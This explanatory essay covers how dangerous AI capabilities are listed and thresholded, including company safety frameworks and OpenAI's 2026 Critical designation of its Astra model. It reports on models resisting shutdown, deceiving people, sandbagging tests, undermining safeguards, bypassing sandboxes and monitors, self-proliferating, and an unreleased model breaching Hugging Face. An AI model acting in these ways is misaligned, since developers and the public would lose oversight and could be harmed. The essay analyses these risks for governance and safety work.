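# How working groups define dangerous AI capabilities, and what their lists are used for

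## What a dangerous capability is and how a list of them is used

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to very large harm, through human misuse or the model's own actions. Help with making a biological weapon is the standard example, and skill at breaking into computer networks is another. AI companies, governments and expert bodies keep lists of these capabilities, mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. A company may test a new model for each listed capability before release, then add safeguards or hold the model back if the results are bad. A government may require the company to report the results. The list often comes from a working group, which is a group of people from several organisations convened for that one task.

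Capability, propensity, risk and harm are easily confused. A capability is an ability, whether or not anyone uses it, while a propensity is a tendency to use an ability in a certain way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate tests for the two. One set would measure what a model can do, and the other, called alignment evaluations, would look for harmful tendencies, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied. A model that is skilled at deception but has no tendency to deceive would pass the alignment evaluations and still cause concern, because a user with bad intent could exploit that skill. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its alignment fails.

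Harm is damage, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared. Many of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both harmful and useful ends. For example, a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help terrorists find new toxins (Koessler et al., 2024).

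### The first widely used list

The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues also contains the first widely used list of dangerous capabilities, which has nine entries. The paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and non-profit research groups. No government convened them, and the list has no legal effect.

| Capability | What the model would be able to do |
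|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in software or hardware, write code to exploit them, avoid detection inside a network |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person, impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and get them to act against their usual judgement |
| Political strategy | Plan well enough, among many actors, to help someone gain and use political influence |
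| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or contribute to building new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or adapt existing ones |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and deployment apart, and know facts about itself and its surroundings |
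| Self-proliferation | Escape its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run many other AI systems |

The authors chose the entries by their own judgement. They describe no vote, survey or scoring procedure, though they credit two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. They call the list non-exhaustive. It leaves out broadly useful skills that an attacker would also want, such as browsing the internet. They also set aside harm from models that do important jobs badly, and "structural" risks that depend mostly on how AI interacts with politics and the economy.

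"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine capabilities that bear on extreme harm, defined as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Most of the nine are offensive skills, but situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. According to the paper, the worst scenarios would probably involve several of these capabilities together.

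The list doesn't specify the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. In the case of persuasion, any competent advertising copywriter is effective at shaping beliefs, and so, to some extent, is any chatbot. Someone who wants to act on that entry still has to decide how much persuasion is too much and what to do when a model reaches that level.

### From a harm scenario to a duty

Analysts turn a broad worry into a usable list entry in a series of steps. Biology is a good running example because companies have come to use similar wording in that area.

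Analysts start with a harm scenario, a concrete and very bad outcome such as a biological attack that kills many people. They then write a threat model, which sets out the specific steps by which an actor or a system could cause that harm. One common division of the biological path has five stages, which are ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Analysts look along the path for the critical step, where most attempts now fail and a model could plausibly help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) treats obtaining materials and troubleshooting laboratory protocols as bottlenecks of this kind. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its papers are good evidence of those companies' practices but weaker evidence that the practices are right.

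The next part is the capability statement, which describes what a model would have to be able to do at the critical step. A capability threshold adds a level to that statement, at which safeguards, reports or other measures become due. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all its members in May 2025 used some variation on one biological threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. This threshold concerns uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of success compared with other available means. The Forum concedes that each company has to judge for itself what counts as significant, and that this makes comparison between companies difficult. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews several similar complaints and proposes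 that standards bodies agree on a taxonomy of smaller "precursory" capabilities, the components from which the dangerous ones are built.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has the capability, and to what degree. If testers get a model to do something, it can do it, but a failure is weaker evidence because they may have asked in the wrong way. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

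A developer that finds a worrying result can pause training, restrict who may use the model, tighten security around it, or report the finding to a regulator and to other developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), company policies usually apply two thresholds in sequence. The first concerns what the model could do without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies the second, which is whether current safeguards reduce the risk enough for training or release to go ahead. This "if-then" form lets a company decide how it will respond before the capability exists and hold off on protections until they are needed.

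The same paper gives four features that make a risk suitable for this treatment. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools pose, the harm must be very large, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm could come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. A path can be credible without being likely, because the Forum accepts improbable scenarios if the outcome is bad enough.

### Four kinds of threshold

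The threshold in the biological example is based on a capability, but a developer or regulator could base one on something else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four types of threshold: compute, risk, capability and outcome.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and classes models above it as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A 2023 US executive order, which also defined the "dual-use foundation model", set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training starts. But compute is a crude proxy for danger, because better training methods can produce a risky model with less of it,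 and a large model may have only harmless skills. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such thresholds put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, and make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was fine. But AI lacks the decades of failure data that aviation has. Koessler and colleagues note that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is split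 between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A firm threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates.

An outcome threshold is based on intolerable outcomes and scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them. Evaluators test whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum cites Meta's February 2025 framework as the template for this approach.

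Capability thresholds prevailed mainly because they are a workable compromise. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and evaluators can measure them more readily than risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that capability thresholds were the most common type in company frameworks. However, Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds seemed mostly to consider whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and not how likely that was. They recommended first choosing an acceptable level of risk, using it to help set the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on that threshold for decisions. There is little sign that companies have done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance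 as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what it would take to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. It follows the structure of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which calculates risk from the number of actors, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that the steps of an attempt succeed, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

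Suppose 200 people a year attempt some harmful project, once each. Without an AI model, 5% of them get past the critical technical step. Of those who do, 2% also manage everything else, such as money, secrecy and delivery. The overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which gives 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years on average. If each success kills 500 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year.

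Now a company releases a model that raises the success rate at the critical step from 5% to 20%. The overall rate goes up to 0.4% and expected deaths to 400 a year, an increase of 300. Suppose that society has chosen to tolerate at most 50 added deaths a year from the model. The uplift at which the limit is reached is

added deaths allowed ÷ (attempts × chance of passing all other steps × deaths per success)

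= 50 ÷ (200 × 0.02 × 500) = 0.025.

So the capability threshold should be set at 2.5 percentage points of uplift on the critical step, meaning that people with the model succeed 7.5% of the time. The model in the example is far above that threshold. But nobody knows how many people attempt this, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Attempts per year | Uplift allowed at the critical step | Success rate at which the limit is reached |
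|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 points | 30% |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.25 points | 5.25% |

The same model is within the limit with 20 attempts a year, but with 2,000, almost any measurable help from it would exceed the limit. A tenfold error in the deaths per success, or in the chance of passing the other steps, changes the result just as much. The limit itself is no more certain. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable likelihoods from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

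The example also assumes that the model changes only the success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates this "efficacy uplift" from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. If the model leads another 200 people to try without making them better at it, expected deaths still rise by 100 a year, which breaks the limit even though there is no uplift at the critical step.

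Koessler and colleagues also advise stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks. In the example, a model that doubles the success rate at the critical step adds 100 deaths a year if the rate began at 5%, but ten if it began at 0.5%. Both cases would meet a threshold that reads "doubles the chance of success".

The risk a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose five models come out in turn, each adding 40 deaths a year over the one before. If each is compared only with its predecessor, all five stay under the limit of 50, even though together they add 200. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the online resources of 2023, prevents this, but it may hold a careful company to a standard that its competitors have dropped. The Forum treats the choice as an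 open question, and its members have answered it differently.

### How experts find the capabilities

Threat modelling supplies the steps in such a calculation. Developers adapted it from computer security and national security work. Analysts may start from a catastrophe and work out how a model could assist it, or start from what models can do and project how someone might misuse that. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both. Analysts also hold workshops with specialists, run tabletop exercises and study how earlier technologies were abused. The results go out of date, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates as attackers change how they use AI and as the balance between attack and defence shifts. The method also misses any path to harm that the participants don't think of.

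Structured expert elicitation produces numerical estimates when no records exist. In the Delphi method and similar methods, experts give estimates separately, see what the others said, and revise. Murray and colleagues use a version called the IDEA protocol. They collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity, then run thousands of random draws through the model so that the result reflects the experts' uncertainty. The result is still based on expert opinion, and a company that wants a low figure can exploit that. As one safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody estimates the total directly.

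In red-teaming, skilled people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI and outside testers tested its skill in cyber operations and its ability to purchase certain chemicals. The Frontier Model Forum considers expert red-teaming well suited to testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas for a biological threat. Red-teaming shows what an expert can get out of a model, but it doesn't measure how much a beginner would gain.

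A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps beginners. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, set both the same task, and compare how many succeed. Trials have to focus on a critical step because detecting a change in overall success would take too many people. With the invented numbers, detecting a rise in overall success from 0.1% to 0.15% would take about 78,000 people in each group, by the usual statistical conventions (5% significance, 80% power). Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% at the critical step would take about 1,500 in each group, which is still a very large trial. Someone must then estimate what the result for that one step means for the whole path. Righetti did this in work that Murray and colleagues describe, which starts from a supposed gain of ten percentage points among science undergraduates at a laboratory task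 and estimates the change in the probability of an epidemic.

Finally, developers and researchers monitor incidents. Developers watch how people use released models and warn each other about what they see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* page lists "capabilities of concern" among the subjects its members share information about. Cybercrime leaves plenty of evidence. Murray and colleagues cite a study that used more than 12,000 real AI-powered cyber incidents to choose typical attacks, then had experts identify the steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources. Biological attacks are so rare that their absence does little more than set an upper limit on the estimates. In the worked example, a model exactly at the threshold would shorten the average gap between successful attacks from five years to a little over three, and it would take decades of records to notice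 the change.

### What gives a list force

None of these methods obliges anyone to do anything. That depends on the kind of document in which the list appears.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer lists the capabilities it tracks, their thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. The developer writes this policy itself and can change it. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set such thresholds.

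A formal technical standard comes from a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which follows a set procedure for reaching consensus among its participants. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Standards bodies tend to work slowly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks with international risk management standards, credits the frameworks with introducing capability thresholds and evaluation triggers quickly, in response to a pressing need.

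A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can enforce it. Legislators usually keep its terms general, so a code of practice can add detail. Such a code is a set of commitments that organisations may sign to show how they meet a legal duty. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, which is based on Article 56 of the AI Act, is one example.

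One of these forms can contain another. Pistillo noted that the EU code, then still in draft, would commit signatories to adopting a safety and security framework and making it available to the EU's AI Office. A list that a company wrote for its own use would then become part of how it shows compliance with the law. Without such a link, a company that crosses one of its own thresholds has no reporting duty. A reporting duty is a legal or agreed obligation to tell a public body about a capability, a risk assessment or an incident.

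## How AI companies draw up their own lists

AI companies write their lists of dangerous capabilities mostly in-house. Staff propose the entries, executives approve them, and outside experts advise when the company asks. OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to choose entries.

OpenAI (2023) published its first safety framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed in April 2025 and still seems to be in force, although OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. The framework covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

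### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI puts a capability on its main list if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale just described.
4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
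5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to stop it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI doesn't publish how it applies its tests to each category, but biology shows how they might apply. A model could coach a beginner through the laboratory steps of making a known pathogen, so there is a path to harm. Evaluators can test that coaching stage by stage. An outbreak could kill thousands of people. A beginner with only the tools available in 2021 would probably have failed, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

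Most of these tests resemble the features that the Frontier Model Forum looks for in a risk, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source. Measurability differs from the others because it depends on the state of testing, not on how dangerous the capability is. A company that applies it can leave a very dangerous capability off its main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its main list, partly because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the threat. It also pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

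### The High and Critical levels

Three "tracked categories" remain on the main list: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a threat without human intervention |
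| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

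A High capability makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, and a Critical one creates a new kind with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. In 2025 the company had not yet specified those stronger safeguards, so the entry for each Critical level requires it to halt further development until it has.

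Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may be near a threshold. Evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, along with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker might achieve the same. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, so a high score doesn't decide it automatically. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

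OpenAI then looks for safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models that cause the harm by themselves. At the High level, only the cyber category explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment, and the requirement applies to large-scale use inside the company. It exists because a model with strong hacking skills might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

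### Research categories and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI also has a second list of five "research categories", which it studies but has not set High and Critical levels for. They are nuclear and radiological capability, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long attack without human direction), autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources), sandbagging (performing differently on tests than in real use), and undermining safeguards. Several correspond to entries on the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, such as self-proliferation and deception.

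Research categories can still affect a release. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and can undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to account for this when it argues that those safeguards work.

Persuasion is on neither list, although OpenAI had tracked it since 2023. The company removed it in the 2025 revision, saying that persuasion risks don't meet the framework's criteria, which include a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

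OpenAI did not state which of the five tests persuasion fails. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that graded company policies, criticizes the same omission across OpenAI's excluded categories. Persuasion most likely fails the fifth test, since a propaganda campaign usually works slowly and other people can answer it. But this doesn't fit the more extreme cases that the first version of the framework covered. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the old Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that no response by society could deal with a model able to produce such content. He also cited an evaluation generated by OpenAI's own o3 model, which described the company's reasoning as unconvincing and recommended bringing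 persuasion back as at least a research category.

That recommendation seems right. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think persuasion was not ready for a formal threshold, but it created research categories for capabilities that are not ready for one.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation in its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU code of practice. The document's risk categories are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. So OpenAI now assesses manipulation for regulators, even though it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

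### Who has a say at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework. It approves the threat models, reviews test results, judges whether safeguards are sufficient and recommends changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can renew members' one-year terms.

The group only advises. OpenAI says its chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse.

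Outsiders have less influence. OpenAI takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. It commits to independent testing of a model only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and independent testing is available and feasible. The Safety Advisory Group can choose to ask for an independent expert opinion.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

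Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in May 2025, its first major threshold for weapons, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Assessors were to imagine attackers who had funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist knowledge, and compare what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A second threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

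Anthropic also has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, about five months before OpenAI's equivalent. The graders assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Of the 12 companies in the grading study, only Google DeepMind covered all four areas the graders looked for: cyber-offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. It also has an entry on instrumental reasoning, which concerns a model's ability to work around human control in pursuit of a goal. As of May 2025, a model reached the biology level if it could significantly help an actor with few resources and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

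Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most in how much they publish about who makes decisions. The graders gave Anthropic 49% and Google DeepMind 12% on governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to describe in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Google DeepMind may have good internal procedures that its framework doesn't describe.

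### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies compare their lists at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that convenes discussions and publishes briefs but can't make a member adopt a threshold. Its May 2025 brief on biosafety grew out of expert discussions among member firms and people from universities, industry and government. The brief doesn't name the participants or describe how they resolved disagreements, so it is hard to know whether anyone outside the companies changed the result.

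An appendix lists the members' biological thresholds side by side. Each company has one close to the shared idea of helping non-experts, but the details vary.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the help enables | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
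| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline in the quoted wording |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Success at complex chemical and biological work | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Low-skilled actors | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | No baseline in the quoted wording |
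| OpenAI (High) | People with basic relevant technical training | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |

These differences could change the outcome of a test. A model that helps a beginner no more than the best online resources of 2023 did would provide no uplift by Anthropic's measure, but it might by OpenAI's, which uses a 2021 baseline. A model that helps someone make a toxin but not spread it could fit OpenAI's wording, which requires only creation, but not Amazon's, which also requires deployment.

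The labels aren't consistent between companies either. Microsoft's Critical level includes help for low-skilled actors with a known threat, whereas OpenAI puts help for novices with a known threat at High. If one company rates its model High and another rates its model Critical, readers can't tell from the labels alone which model is more dangerous.

In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement that companies should measure uplift for low-skilled people. It also concluded that crossing the threshold should mainly lead to more assessment or more safeguards, because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. No single test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, so the Forum suggests checking several bottlenecks, including whether the model can generate expert-level ideas for threats, help acquire materials, troubleshoot protocols,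 assist with release, and carry out biological research by itself.

The brief didn't define how much uplift counts as significant, which is the most important quantity. It also didn't settle which baseline to use, how much evidence is enough, or how test performance translates into real risk. Several members had a threshold for trained biologists, but not all members agreed on one.

### From a definition to a decision: GPT-6 Astra

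OpenAI made decisions based on its cyber threshold in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion.

"Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model has reached the level. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology skills.

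The August statement led OpenAI to immediately pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and limited access to networks and tools. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* adds that the company began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model before release.

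The US government learned of the delay to Astra's release from OpenAI, which informed it "voluntarily", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced further measures, which it linked to Astra and to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another of its unreleased models. It had paused one kind of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

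On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This corresponds to the first half of the Critical definition.

The designation required OpenAI to have safeguards against both dangers in its framework. These safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing exploits or attacking hardened targets, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The second requirement applied inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and limited access to its strongest cyber functions. The company admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate work by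 businesses and public agencies to fix their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI later gave some defenders access to such functions through a separate model. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all classed as high severity by Firefox's developer, Mozilla, and developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were new. Attackers could use the same skill, so OpenAI's main safeguard is choosing who gets the model.

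OpenAI followed its own rules in most respects. It acted before it was certain, paused work and published its conclusion. But it may not have taken the steps in the right order. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. The rewrite was still in progress two weeks before the designation, and the post of 1 September linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI set out the safeguards for Critical models in that post instead. This might satisfy the instruction to halt development until the company has specified such safeguards, but OpenAI wrote them when it already had a model that needed them.

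No replacement for version 2 seems to have appeared since. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. However, SiliconANGLE, reporting on the August statement, described the framework as 29 pages long, while version 2 has 21 numbered pages. There may have been an intermediate edition, though the thresholds that journalists quoted in August match those of version 2.

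OpenAI's practice has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also says that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### How outside graders scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit, produced the December 2025 grading study. Its staff assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the 2024 Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored governance, and two others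 reviewed the results.

| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

One of the main faults is weak processes for discovering new kinds of risk, on which none of the 12 companies scored above 10%. The companies test for the dangers already on their lists, but they don't commit in their frameworks to looking for others. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Their plans for loss of control consist mostly of research directions.

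*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures a young industry against practices that other industries developed over decades, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what is feasible. The bottom row of the table gives a fairer target of 54%, three times the median, which a company could reach by copying the best existing commitment on each point.

The study has other limits. The graders looked at what companies promise, so a company with strict thresholds and one with uselessly lax thresholds could receive the same score. They didn't check whether companies keep their promises. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from SaferAI, partly because AI Lab Watch counted a wider range of evidence. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The results for Anthropic predate version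 3.0 of its policy.

### The objection that companies can move the bar

Critics object that a company that writes its own thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient. The grading study describes a case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

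OpenAI's 2025 revision attracted similar criticism. The company had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the end of that limit and the other changes. OpenAI said that the low and medium levels had played no practical part in its work. It also wanted to assess each safeguard directly, because it considered its old method of repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place flawed. That is a reasonable technical argument, but the change makes the decision to release a High model depend on whether OpenAI judges its own safeguards sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company but finds the framework a weak commitment, since it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that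 a safeguard works.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI argues that its own restrictions prevent less harm once attackers can use the competitor's model instead. It may use the clause only if it has rigorously confirmed the situation, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they may only slow one down. If several companies had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, and the next release with weaker safeguards would let them all do so again.

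The companies' broader reply is that the science is young and a fixed list would soon be wrong. This argument has some merit. OpenAI's 2025 revision added sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards, which few people would want a framework to ignore. It also came with a log of changes, so outsiders can see what the company altered. The graders accept that discretion may be practical while so much is uncertain, but they criticise revisions made without a stated reason, because outsiders then can't tell whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards.

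The Astra episode is the best evidence in the companies' favor, since OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold to its own flagship model and accepted the resulting delays. But OpenAI also ran the tests, interpreted the threshold and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The law gives outsiders some leverage. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although the graders note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of fines could lead companies to keep their commitments more carefully or to make fewer commitments.

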